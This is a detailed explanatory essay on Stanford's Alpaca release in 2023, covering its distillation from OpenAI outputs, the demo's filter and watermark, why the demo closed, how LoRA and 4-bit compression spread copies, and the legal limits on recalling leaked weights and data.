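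ChatGPT's answers have also reached base models through the web. Guo and colleagues wrote that they trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text from other models. But some of the pages contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from them indirectly. This makes it harder to tell whether a student model learned something from its teacher or its base model had already learned it from another model before fine-tuning.

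Guo and colleagues therefore ran one experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its training data could not have included that model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning without a teacher model, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

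## Why did Stanford release Alpaca and then close the demo?

Alpaca was a by-product of AlpacaFarm, the team's study of how models learn from human feedback. In The Sequence's *Rohan Taori on Stanford's Alpaca, Alpaca Farm and the Future of LLMs*, Taori explained that the team was preparing the study and needed a fine-tuned model to start from. They were surprised by how much easier LLaMA became to use after so little training, and they released Alpaca to share the finding. On 13 March 2023 they published the data, the code that generated it and the training settings, and opened a website where anyone could try the model. About a week later they closed the website but left everything else online.

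### The case for release

Taori and colleagues wrote in their announcement that they released Alpaca so academics could help fix the problems with chatbots. Many people already used chatbots for work, although they made up facts, repeated stereotypes and produced toxic text. Academics had no easy access to a model as capable as text-davinci-003. With a shared model, dataset and code, different groups could run controlled experiments on the same system.

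This part of the argument has held up well. A researcher who only has API access to a model cannot retrain it on different data to see what changes. Researchers soon ran such experiments with Alpaca's data, removing the bad records in one and substituting GPT-4's answers in another. But the argument supports giving the material to academics, and Stanford gave it to everyone. Meta had at least made people apply for LLaMA. Taori and colleagues did not discuss a similar procedure in the announcement, and the Stanford Alpaca datasheet said the data could be downloaded freely.

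The team conceded that publishing the recipe was risky because it would show everyone, including "bad actors", that they could build such a model. It hoped that the same knowledge would prompt "swift defensive action", especially from academics. It judged that the benefits for research outweighed the risks, but did not try to estimate either.

Wang and colleagues had already published much of the method in their work on self-instruct. Stanford showed that it worked on a model as small as LLaMA 7B, for a few hundred dollars. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford who had been head of research at Hugging Face, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out and that somebody was going to fine-tune it first. If he was right, Stanford could have delayed other groups only briefly by not publishing Alpaca. That is plausible but hard to check. Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All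 came out after Alpaca, so we can't tell from their release dates how soon they would have appeared without it.

### Was the further risk "minimal"?

Taori and colleagues then argued that releasing the data, weights and training code would add "minimal further risk", because the recipe was simple and they were publishing it anyway.

Anyone who downloaded the data had to pay only for training, not the up to $500 that Stanford spent generating it. Without the download, someone with an OpenAI account could have run Stanford's generation code with the cheaper gpt-3.5-turbo and produced a similar dataset for about $50. These costs would not stop a fraudster or propagandist with even a small budget, so the team was right about determined attackers.

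The download saved people time as well as money. According to The Stanford Daily, the project took just under two months. Some of that time presumably went on finding a prompt, filters and settings that worked, and people who downloaded the finished file didn't have to repeat that work. They also didn't need an OpenAI account, so they never had to accept the company's terms, and OpenAI had no chance to notice what they were doing and cut them off.

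Many people used Stanford's data. The Koala team added it to its training mixture, and the Microsoft team reused its instructions. Alpaca-LoRA, a version that needed far less memory to train, also used the data. Its Hugging Face page, which samwit's *Update README.md* proposed to amend, describes the model as fitted to the Stanford dataset. Some of these developers would have paid for their own data if necessary, as Nomic did for GPT4All, but a hobbyist with one GPU would have been less likely to pay. The dataset therefore probably gave little help to a determined attacker but considerably increased the number of copies, so "minimal" describes only the first effect.

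The team's reasoning also has a weakness. It assessed the risk of releasing the data as if the recipe were already public, but publishing the recipe was also the team's decision. If developers assess risk this way, each further release looks harmless because of the one before it. The team did, however, weigh the recipe separately first.

Stanford initially held back Alpaca's weights and training code for reasons other than safety. In the release-day draft of the announcement, Taori and colleagues wrote that they had asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights and would release the training code once Hugging Face's software officially supported LLaMA.

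The team also changed how it described the release. It called Alpaca a strong "open-source" model in the draft's title, but a "replicable" one in the current title. In *Update README.md*, an edit to the project's code repository, tatsu-lab changed "an open-source release" to "releasing a reproducible model". Taori later told The Sequence that Alpaca was "not actually open-source", because its licence ruled out commercial use. "Replicable" was also the better word because the team had mostly released what others needed to reproduce the model.

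### The demo's safeguards

The team treated the demo as a separate risk. It could spread harmful content and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier, since visitors needed neither a GPU nor programming skill. But the team had done only a small evaluation and wanted the public to find failures it had missed. Visitors could flag bad answers on the site.

Stanford took three precautions with the demo. The terms of use allowed only non-commercial uses that complied with LLaMA's licence. A filter used OpenAI's moderation service to screen out content that OpenAI's policies define as harmful, so Stanford depended on OpenAI for its filter as well as its data. Stanford also added a statistical watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that readers do not notice but a program can detect.

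The watermark used a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland had published that January. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the preceding token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, apparently at random. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would. Someone who knows the sorting rule can count the green tokens in a text and calculate

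z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose that γ is one half and that 70 of 100 tokens are green. Then z is 4, and an unmarked text would reach that count by chance only about once in 25,000 times. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same, but an unmarked text would do as well about 6% of the time. Short answers are therefore hard to identify, and Alpaca tended to give short answers. Taori and colleagues promised only that others could detect its text "with some probability".

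All three precautions applied to the website, and none were built into the model. The team warned in its README that it had not yet fine-tuned Alpaca to be safe and harmless. The filter screened text outside the model, and the software that chose the tokens added the watermark, so someone who ran the same weights on another computer would get neither.

Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could get around the measures once the team released the weights, or if users trained their own models. Anyone who had LLaMA and could rent a few GPUs could train a copy from the first day, because the data and settings were already online. The team said it hoped the measures would advance good practice and help develop "community norms" for releasing models, and they may also have deterred casual misuse.

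### Why the demo closed

In a note added to the announcement, the team wrote that it was closing the demo because of "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". It also wrote that the demo had mostly achieved its goal of making the research accessible.

Stanford did not say how much hosting cost, but it could easily have exceeded the cost of building the model. At $4.17 per GPU-hour, the upper limit for Stanford's training run, running one GPU continuously for a week would cost about $700, and a demo this popular probably needed several. Unlike the one-time cost of training, the cost of a free demo keeps growing with the number of visitors.

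The team also did not say what had got past the filters. Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* said there was no word about exactly what went wrong. Solomon's opinion piece, *Elon Musk's Vision for AI Has Been Turned on Its Head*, mentioned "wildly offensive text" but gave no example.

The filters probably didn't work well. The team reported in the datasheet that it had found no offensive responses in preliminary testing, but the data it checked consisted mostly of everyday tasks, and visitors to a public website could ask for anything. In Wang, Ivison and colleagues' hate-speech test, a larger LLaMA trained on the same data produced toxic text more than half the time, so a filter on such a model has to catch nearly all harmful output by itself.

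Gizmodo, TechSpot and AI Business all quoted a statement from Stanford that gives only the two reasons in the team's note. Neither reason is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently. But several headlines blamed hallucination, including Gizmodo's and TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns*. AI Business' *That Was Fast* claims that Alpaca hallucinated so much that the team took it down.

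Hallucination is also a poor explanation for the closure because the team had known about it from the start. The team warned in its announcement that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate often, even compared with text-davinci-003, and showed it wrongly naming Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania. The team opened the demo anyway. A filter for harmful content would not normally catch a wrong capital either, so "inadequacies" more likely refers to offensive or dangerous text. False answers may have added to the team's worries, but there is no public evidence that they were the deciding reason for closing the demo.

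The demo had probably closed by the evening of 20 March, about a week after it opened, but the exact date is uncertain. The Stanford Daily gives it as 21 March, but also puts the closure less than a week after the release, and 21 March was eight days after. Solomon's undated article places The Register's report of the closure "late Monday night". Alpaca came out on Monday 13 March, and the coverage puts the closure in the following week, so that would be 20 March. Solomon's article is a weak source, since it is a commentary and confuses LLaMA's release with Alpaca's. The time difference could explain the disagreement, since late Monday evening in the United States was already Tuesday 21 March in Britain, where The Register began.

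### What the closure changed

The team withdrew very little:

| Item | On 13 March | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Public demo, with filter and watermark | Open | Closed |
| Training data | Available | Available |
| Code for generating the data | Available | Available |
| Training settings | Available | Available |
| Training code | Promised | Available |
| Weights | Promised, if Meta agreed | Still planned, and later published as a weight diff |

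Closing the demo stopped people without technical skills from using Stanford's copy of Alpaca, which prevented the easiest kind of misuse. It also removed the button for flagging bad answers, the team's simplest way of learning about failures. The team still asked users in the README to report worrying behaviour. In a copy of the README that Ecosyste.ms collected in May 2025, more than two years later, the demo was still "suspended until further notice".

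After Stanford closed its demo, people could still get working copies of Alpaca made by others, although Gizmodo told its readers they could not. On 16 March, before the closure, Willison (2023) had linked to instructions from Replicate, a company that had trained its own copy. By 2 April, The Stanford Daily was pointing readers to a live demo of Alpaca-LoRA on Hugging Face.

The team told AI Business that it still planned to publish the weights, so it had probably not come to think the model too dangerous to share. Its decisions were consistent, because it had always seen the demo as a separate risk and thought that releasing the data added little risk. But the version it withdrew had a filter, a watermark and terms of use. Anyone who wanted Alpaca after that had to train a copy or find someone else's, and that copy had those protections only if its developer had added them.

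### How others saw the release

Willison was delighted by Alpaca. On the day of the release, he set up a web page for searching all 52,000 training records and wrote that language models on personal devices were arriving much faster than he had expected. LLaMA's restrictive licence didn't bother him much, because he was more interested in what Alpaca proved. He noticed that the method "echoes" model extraction, an attack in which someone sends a model many requests and trains a copy on the replies, but he didn't think Alpaca quite counted as one.

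Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who researches how to keep advanced AI under control, wrote in a thread on 14 March that any company offering broad access to its model, even through a paid API, was giving competitors its "business crown jewels". He compared a base model to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and fine-tuning to a mask that the company makes for it. Anyone with their own base model, he argued, could now copy another company's fine-tuning from its model's outputs. He wrote that a legal ban on selling such copies had never been tested, and that if a company enforced one, the copies would appear on BitTorrent instead. He expected AI companies to profit only if they had some other advantage, hid their models' inputs and outputs from customers, or could successfully sue the copiers.

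Some readers objected that distillation was nothing new. Yudkowsky replied that they had missed how cheap it had become to replace a company's private fine-tuning examples. Companies had counted on those examples to keep competitors away, and Alpaca showed that a competitor with a comparable base model could get a substitute set for a few hundred dollars.

Few outsiders met that condition in 2023, and the Berkeley experiments two months later showed how much it mattered. Yudkowsky was right that fine-tuning offered little protection by itself, but his phrase "nearly-clone" overstated what copying could achieve with the base models then available. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* took up his argument and added that the next copies might start from larger versions of LLaMA and learn from GPT-4. Within a month, other developers had done each of these in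 separate models.

Yudkowsky was also open about being selective in what he shared. When a reader asked whether building the largest models might no longer be profitable, he called this the "obvious implication" and added that he would not have shared a thought about AI business with the opposite implication. The thread therefore gives only one side of the case, and Yudkowsky was glad to discourage investment. He did not object in the thread to Stanford's decision to publish.

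Kiela supported the release. He told The Stanford Daily that one of the safest ways to proceed with the technology was "to make sure that it is not in too few hands", and he was encouraged to see a university doing such research in the open. Taori made a similar case to The Sequence. He said that problems with language models involve different communities, norms and cultures, so more people should help develop the models, and that open releases invite them to do so. Neither addressed the possibility that some of those people would misuse the models, although Taori acknowledged new risks and thought openly available models would help researchers study them. Alpaca also did less to spread control of the technology than Kiela might have hoped, because the base model still came from Meta and the training answers from OpenAI.

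## How fast did the data, the recipe and the copies spread?

Eric Wang, who had finished a master's degree at Stanford in 2020, copied Alpaca's training data into his own project about six hours after the release. By the next evening he had trained a copy of Alpaca on a single gaming graphics card and put it online for anyone to download. Four days later, while Stanford's own demo was still open, another developer had Alpaca running on a phone.

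### The first eight days

Version control software records the time of every change to a project's files, so the chronology can be fairly exact. The files that Taori and colleagues released were saved at 8:15 a.m. Pacific time on 13 March. The public may have seen them somewhat later, so the first intervals in this table could be a few hours too long.

| Date and Pacific time, 2023 | Event | Time since Stanford's stamp |
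|---|---|---|
| 13 March, 8:15 a.m. | Stanford's team saves the data and the announcement | – |
| 13 March, 2:34 p.m. | Wang copies the data into his project, Alpaca-LoRA | 6 hours |
| 14 March, 8:47 p.m. | Wang offers trained weights and an online demo | 37 hours |
| 16 March, 3:58 a.m. | A developer called antimatter15 creates alpaca.cpp | 68 hours |
| 16 March | Replicate's guide to retraining Alpaca is online | 3 days |
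| 18 March | A developer shows Alpaca on a Pixel 7 Pro phone | 5 days |
| 20 or 21 March | Stanford closes its demo | 7 or 8 days |
| 21 March | A beginner's guide to running Alpaca on a Mac appears | 8 days |

Wang stated his aim on the first day. In *Alpaca (Low-Rank Edition)* (2023), a project description stamped 5:50 p.m., he wrote that the code was for reproducing Stanford's results. The next afternoon he marked the files "Ready to go", although according to *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) he was still running the training himself and would upload the weights when it finished. Less than six hours later they were up, along with a link to a demo on Colab, a Google service that runs code in a web browser. (The Stanford Daily's article of 2 April says that Wang published Alpaca-LoRA "last week", which is more than a week too late.)

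Wang did this without the weights and the training code, which Stanford had held back. He wrote his own short training script. Stanford was waiting for Hugging Face's software to support LLaMA officially, but Wang used an unofficial version that the programmer Jason Phang had written. His users didn't have to apply to Meta for LLaMA, because the script downloaded a copy that somebody had uploaded to Hugging Face. Wang knew this was a problem, and his to-do list in *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) included "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

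Wang judged his copy comparable to Stanford's, "though possibly with more minor mistakes". His evidence was both models' answers to eight prompts, a very small sample but an easy one to check. Both models named Emmanuel Macron as king of France and listed territories among Canada's provinces. Wang's copy failed a simple programming exercise that Stanford's model got right. On another exercise, which asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, Wang's program was correct, while Stanford's printed eleven.

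Replicate, a company that runs AI models for customers, published step-by-step instructions for a more conventional method, which needed one or more A100s for a few hours. Willison (2023) linked to them on 16 March in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*. Few people own an A100, but anyone could rent one. Replicate's own copy worked, so within three days a second group had shown that Stanford's published material was enough to reproduce the model.

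The alpaca.cpp project let users run the model without training it themselves. Its developer merged Wang's weights into LLaMA, compressed the result to about 4 GB and added a simple chat program. The instructions in *Alpaca.cpp* consist of one download and a few typed commands, and the demonstration video shows the model answering on a MacBook Air. The file contained all of LLaMA as well as the fine-tuning, so users needed nothing else from Meta, Stanford or OpenAI.

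The project offered that file through BitTorrent and IPFS, networks in which users can pass files to one another. Both identify a file by a code calculated from its contents, so anyone with a copy can supply it, even if the original source is offline. The developer added a disclaimer that the weights were for research only, citing LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's ban on training competing models.

The creation time for alpaca.cpp comes from Ecosyste.ms and shows only when the project began, since the developer started from a copy of an existing program. A working version existed by 18 March, when Rupesh Sreeraman posted that he had Alpaca running on his Pixel 7 Pro. His phone version was adapted from alpaca.cpp. *What is Stanford's Alpaca AI?* reproduces his post.

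Getting the program to work could still be hard. simpleuserhere, apparently Sreeraman under another name, spent much of the Reddit discussion *Alpaca 7B language model running on my Pixel 7* helping people who could not compile it. "Every time I manage to fix one issue, there's another one", one of them wrote. Another asked for an app to install instead. Pirate Wires (2023) published its Mac guide because its author found the previous guide, written for people who could program, too hard for most readers. For someone with no technical skills, then, Stanford's website was easier to use than most of these copies, though Wang's Colab demo was almost as easy.

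### How LoRA made training fit on one card

Stanford estimated that ordinary fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA needs 112 GB of memory. Wang used an Nvidia RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. He made the training fit by using LoRA and storing the base model's weights at lower precision.

A language model consists largely of matrices, big tables of weights. At each step it multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

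h = Wx + BAx

In the smallest LLaMA, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. The product BA is the same size as W, but it can only represent fairly simple changes. LoRA relies on such changes being enough, which is plausible for instruction tuning if the base model already has most of what a chatbot needs.

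Most of the memory saving comes from storing fewer numbers. Ordinary training stores four numbers for every weight, but a frozen weight needs only one, the weight itself. This reduces the memory needed from 112 GB to about 28 GB, according to the Stanford README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, plus a little for A and B.

That was still slightly too much for Wang's card. He used bitsandbytes, a software library by Tim Dettmers, to load each frozen weight in one byte instead of four, which reduced the base model to about 7 GB and left room for the rest of the calculation. Training took less than five hours. At its maximum power of 450 watts, the card would have used at most 2.25 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs less than a dollar in most homes.

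LoRA also made the results easy to share. According to Stanford's README, the method applies to three matrices in each layer. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, so with the sizes above, A and B would contain about 6.3 million numbers in total and take up roughly 25 MB. Wang could publish his fine-tuning as a small add-on for users to combine with LLaMA.

### How 4-bit compression made the models fit on laptops and phones

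Running a model takes less memory than training it, but the weights still have to fit in memory. Willison gave the size of LLaMA 7B as 13.48 GB with 16 bits per weight, and about 4 GB with 4 bits. Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA without a powerful graphics card, did this compression. Alpaca.cpp was based on llama.cpp.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program cannot simply round every weight to the same 16 numbers. It divides the weights into blocks of 32 and finds the largest weight in each block, ignoring signs. If that is m, it stores each weight w as

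q = round(7w/m)

which is a whole number from −7 to 7, and recovers an approximate weight as qm/7. Suppose that the largest weight in a block is 0.07. A weight of 0.034 becomes 3, and the program later reads it back as 0.03. Each block also needs room for its own m. In the format of March 2023, that added one bit per weight, which is why the file was about 4.2 GB instead of 3.4 GB.

| Task with LLaMA 7B | Memory for the weights and training numbers |
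|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 112 GB |
| LoRA, base model at 32 bits per weight | 28 GB |
| LoRA, base model at 8 bits | About 7 GB |
| Running the model at 16 bits | 13.5 GB |
| Running the model at 4 bits | About 4 GB |

These figures leave out working space and the operating system. One user in the Reddit discussion ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and reported that it used 6 to 7 GB and produced about one word a second. The same user thought a phone would need at least 8 GB, which only expensive phones had. The Stanford Daily reported that 4 GB was enough for Alpaca-LoRA on a Raspberry Pi. That may be technically possible, because plain LLaMA had already run on a 4 GB Pi, though at ten seconds per token.

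Most of this software was only days older than Alpaca. Willison recorded the Raspberry Pi result on 11 March and plain LLaMA on a Pixel 6 on 13 March, at 26 seconds per token. By the next day, someone had reached one second per token on an older phone. Developers could therefore run LLaMA on small devices before Alpaca gave them an instruction-tuned model worth running.

Rounding the weights makes a model less accurate, and in mid-March nobody had measured by how much for Alpaca. Willison pointed out on the day of the release that Stanford had probably tested the full-size model, and that he had not seen a robust comparison with the 4-bit version. Stanford's result of 90 wins to 89 therefore does not show how good the laptop copy was, because that copy differed from Stanford's model in both training method and compression.

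### Copies of copies

Developers soon built on Alpaca as well as reproducing it. Vicuna came out 17 days after Alpaca, with a training recipe that LMSYS had adapted from Stanford's. Koala, which was trained partly on Alpaca's records, followed on day 21, and Microsoft's GPT-4 version, which reused Alpaca's instructions, on day 24. On 16 April, day 34, Willison wrote about a version of Vicuna that ran entirely in a web browser, so by then users could use it without installing a program.

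The GPT4All project took only the idea from Stanford and gathered its own data. At the end of March, Willison (2023) called it the easiest way to run a LLaMA-based chatbot at home, because it came with ready-made programs for Mac, Windows and Linux. People who had failed to compile alpaca.cpp two weeks earlier could use GPT4All instead.

The data also spread into other languages. A later project description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists machine translations into Portuguese, Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and Asturian. A Turkish version with 39,800 records was on Hugging Face by 18 May 2023, 66 days after the release. Bulgarian, Czech, German and Spanish versions, which Hugging Face shows as last updated in March 2024, have about 51,800 records each. All five Hugging Face versions were translated from a cleaned copy of Stanford's file, so they were two steps removed from the original.

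Even developers who used none of the data adopted its layout of instruction, input and output. Someone converted the human-written examples behind Dolly, another 2023 chatbot, into Alpaca's format. In PyTorch's widely used fine-tuning library, *alpaca_dataset* supports a "family of Alpaca-style datasets" and loads Stanford's by default.

Some of these projects have stayed active longer than Stanford's. Stanford's team last changed its code in July 2024, while Ecosyste.ms shows a March 2026 update to AlpacaDataCleaned, the volunteers' corrected dataset.

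### Counting the copies

Stanford and most of the other developers kept their code on GitHub, which shows how many stars and forks each project has. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the whole project in another user's account. A fork of Alpaca includes the 52,002 training records. The first row below comes from The Stanford Daily and the other two from Ecosyste.ms.

| Date | Stars | Forks |
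|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2023 | More than 17,500 | More than 2,400 |
| 9 May 2025 | 29,979 | 4,053 |
| 29 May 2026 | 30,252 | 3,991 |

The project reached nearly 60% of its 2026 totals in its first 20 days. This mainly measures attention, which came in a burst and then faded. The number of forks fell in the last year of the table, although users made about 76 new ones. They must therefore have removed roughly 140 others, presumably by deleting projects or accounts. Deleting a fork does not affect files that people have already downloaded.

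Forking the code takes one click, and most people who do it may never train anything, so The Stanford Daily overstated what they were doing when it described them as "creating their own iteration of the model". The fork count also leaves out many real copies. The most influential one does not appear to be among the forks, because Wang put Stanford's data into a new project. The count also excludes alpaca.cpp, which GitHub lists as a fork of llama.cpp. By May 2024, a year after its developer had stopped updating it, alpaca.cpp had 10,260 stars and 921 forks of its own.

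Hugging Face counts downloads of the dataset from its own site:

| Approximate date | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 86,300 | 636 |
| April 2025 | 48,700 | 747 |
| Mid-2026 | 83,636 | 992 |

The 2024 figures come from *Dataset Base*, a list of datasets by the user meccanicamente, and the 2025 figures come from the page of Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group that published the data. The newest figures come from an index of research papers, in its entry for the dataset by Taori and colleagues. The figures are probably monthly totals, since a contributor to the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* says the site's ordinary download figure covers a rolling 30 days. That would also explain how the figure could fall between 2024 and 2025.

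The fall means little because Hugging Face changed how it counts downloads in between. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, it used to count each time a program loaded the data through its own software, and missed manual downloads. Since September 2024, it has counted everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download. The same person can still be counted many times. A machine that downloaded the dataset again every hour would add 720 downloads a month, so about 116 such machines could produce the whole 2026 figure. Some of the traffic is probably automatic testing, since PyTorch's library loads the data by default.

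The data can no longer be recalled. GitHub and Hugging Face could delete the copies on their own servers, but not those on users' computers. If only one in a hundred of those 83,636 downloads left a new copy on a user's computer, that would still be more than 800 new copies in a month, three years after the release. The likes are a steadier sign of interest, and they rose by almost a third between 2025 and 2026.

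The download counts are much worse evidence of how many models people made. One download can lead to several models or none, and a researcher may download the file many times while training a single model. Some derivatives had hardly any users. Hugging Face's page showed 10 downloads for the Bulgarian translation, 15 for the Czech one and 28 each for the German and Spanish.

They are no evidence about harm. Running the 4 GB file on a laptop sends nothing to Stanford, OpenAI or anyone else, so no company would have a record of whether a person used it to write poems or fraudulent emails.

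## What could still be withdrawn, and until when?

Stanford could close its demo at any time because the model ran on computers it controlled. Everything else it had released was a file people could copy or a method they could learn, and Stanford could not withdraw it once they had. Other organisations had the same problem. Meta wanted to stop the spread of LLaMA, OpenAI had banned using its outputs to build competing models, and ShareGPT had made its users' conversations easy to download in bulk.

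The dates in this table are approximate, because somebody may have made an earlier copy without announcing it.

| Part | Who could withdraw it | How | When that stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca's demo | Stanford | Close the website | Never |
| LLaMA's weights | Meta | Refuse access, request removal | About 3 March 2023, when the torrent appeared |
| The recipe | Stanford | Not publish it | 13 March, though most of it was public in 2022 |
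| Alpaca's training data | Stanford | Delete the file | 13 March, about six hours after release |
| Alpaca's weights | Stanford | Not publish them | 14 March, when Eric Wang uploaded a similar model |
| ShareGPT's conversations | ShareGPT | Close the public interface | When somebody first downloaded them in bulk, by late March |
| Derivatives | Each developer | Delete the files | When somebody else downloaded them |

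### Meta's removal requests

Soon after the leak, Meta began sending takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects websites from liability for their users' uploads if they remove material when a copyright owner complains. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted one request in which Meta called a user's copy of LLaMA an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Vice reported that he also warned users not to upload the weights.

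By then, LLaMA was available through several torrents. CyberScoop reported that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's research page on GitHub.

On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, a firm acting for Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. The firm said that most or all of the project's forks also infringed Meta's copyright, so GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 repositories. The request did not affect the torrents or the copies that people had already downloaded.

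Meta's legal position was also uncertain. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just instructions for turning an input into an output.

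One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody writes a model's weights. The distinction is reasonable, but they present it as their own view of an unsettled question.

Under the DMCA, a user can contest a takedown request by sending a counter-notice, and the website may then restore the material unless the complainant goes to court. To keep a contested copy of LLaMA's weights offline, Meta might have had to sue and risk a ruling that nobody owned them. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested its requests.

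One draft counter-notice, dated 31 March, appears in a note on GitHub below a request to write it. The name and address are blank, and there is no sign that anyone sent it. It includes the same argument about weights being functional and a weaker one, that LLaMA can't be copyrighted because its training data is mostly in the public domain. The author of a web page usually still owns the copyright even if anyone can read the page.

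Meta's licence limited LLaMA to noncommercial research, but it bound only the researchers who had agreed to it when they applied for the model. To stop people who had downloaded the torrent from 4chan, Meta would have needed a copyright claim.

### The recipe

Stanford could have deleted its instructions from GitHub, but people who had read them would still have known what to do. Copyright would not have stopped them from using the method. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not give its owner control over the system. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes this as a deliberate limit, meant to leave useful methods open to competitors.

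Stanford could therefore protect the recipe only by keeping it secret. Even that would have achieved little, because Wang and colleagues had already published most of it in their work on self-instruct.

### Could OpenAI have recalled the data?

OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Henderson and Lemley quote a version dated 14 March 2023, the day after Alpaca came out, but Taori and colleagues had already cited the ban in their announcement, so an earlier version must have included it. Their three reasons for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca were this ban, LLaMA's licence and the lack of adequate safety measures.

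A noncommercial licence did not necessarily satisfy OpenAI's terms, because a free chatbot can also compete with a paid one. The Stanford team had reported that Alpaca performed about as well as the OpenAI model it learned from. OpenAI might therefore have had grounds to close the team's account or sue. Closing the account would have stopped the team from generating more data, but not from using or sharing what it already had. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had gone to court over such terms, only of companies that had suspended accounts.

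OpenAI could not have relied on copyright either. On 16 March 2023, three days after Alpaca's release, the US Copyright Office published guidance that it would not register text a machine had produced without creative input from a person. In the Office's view, asking for a poem is not usually enough, because the machine still determines the rhymes and the words. OpenAI's terms also gave customers whatever rights the company had in the outputs, so if anyone owned the 52,002 records, it was more likely to be Stanford.

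That left OpenAI's terms of use, a contract Stanford had presumably accepted, since it had an account and used the API. People who downloaded the data from GitHub had not. Henderson and Lemley argue that terms of use bind at most the people who deal with the company, so they would not bind a stranger who finds an output that a customer posted online.

OpenAI could have changed its terms, but the changes would not have bound people who had never accepted them. Newman and Sawicki (2026) warn in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that AI companies can use their own fine print to settle disputed questions, such as who owns an output. That power is greatest over their customers and much weaker over a file that a customer has already made public.

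### Would the contract hold even against a customer?

A court might also have refused to enforce the ban against Stanford. In the United States, copyright is federal law, while state law mostly governs contracts. If a contract claim amounts to a private version of copyright, a judge can dismiss it as preempted by federal law. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, since a company could otherwise use a standard contract to claim rights that Congress had decided not to give it.

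Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. These cases concern databases and websites, but the arguments also apply to chatbot outputs:

| Case | Dispute | Result for the contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, 1996 | A buyer used a database commercially despite its licence | Allowed |
| *Genius v. Google*, 2022 | Google displayed song lyrics that Genius's users had transcribed | Preempted |
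| *X v. Bright Data*, 2024 | Bright Data collected and sold public posts from X | Preempted |
| *Reddit v. Anthropic*, 2026 | Anthropic allegedly collected Reddit posts to train its AI | Not preempted, and sent back to a state court |

Henderson and Lemley consider *Genius* almost identical to a dispute over imitation. Genius did not own the lyrics but tried to use its terms to control how others used its transcriptions. OpenAI would be doing the same with text it did not own. In the *X* case, the judge said standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users could create a private copyright system and take away the public's right to fair use. Henderson and Lemley think the AI companies' bans on building competing models are the terms most likely to fail. Courts may also object to these bans on competition grounds, because the companies sell to everyone on the condition that customers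 don't compete.

The result could depend on where OpenAI sued. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) lists five federal appeals courts in which copyright apparently never overrides a contract. The presumption favours preemption in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the contract in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where OpenAI and Stanford are based. Henderson and Lemley are less sure about the Ninth Circuit and list it as a place where preemption is perhaps becoming more accepted.

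Two rulings support the opposite view. *Position* (2026) cites *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*, where a court in 2015 allowed a database owner to enforce its terms against scraping even if the database had no copyright protection. In March 2026, the judge in the Reddit case also ruled against preemption. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026), the judge found that Reddit's posts were the kind of material copyright covers, but that its claims were not equivalent to copyright claims.

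That ruling would give OpenAI only limited help, because the judge was deciding only which court should hear the case, and Reddit had complained about more than copying. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes the judge's list of grounds, which includes "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", strain on Reddit's servers and false statements by Anthropic. The word "purpose" might help OpenAI, since its ban depends on why a customer collects the text. But OpenAI sold Stanford the outputs, so Stanford had no need to sneak in or overload a server.

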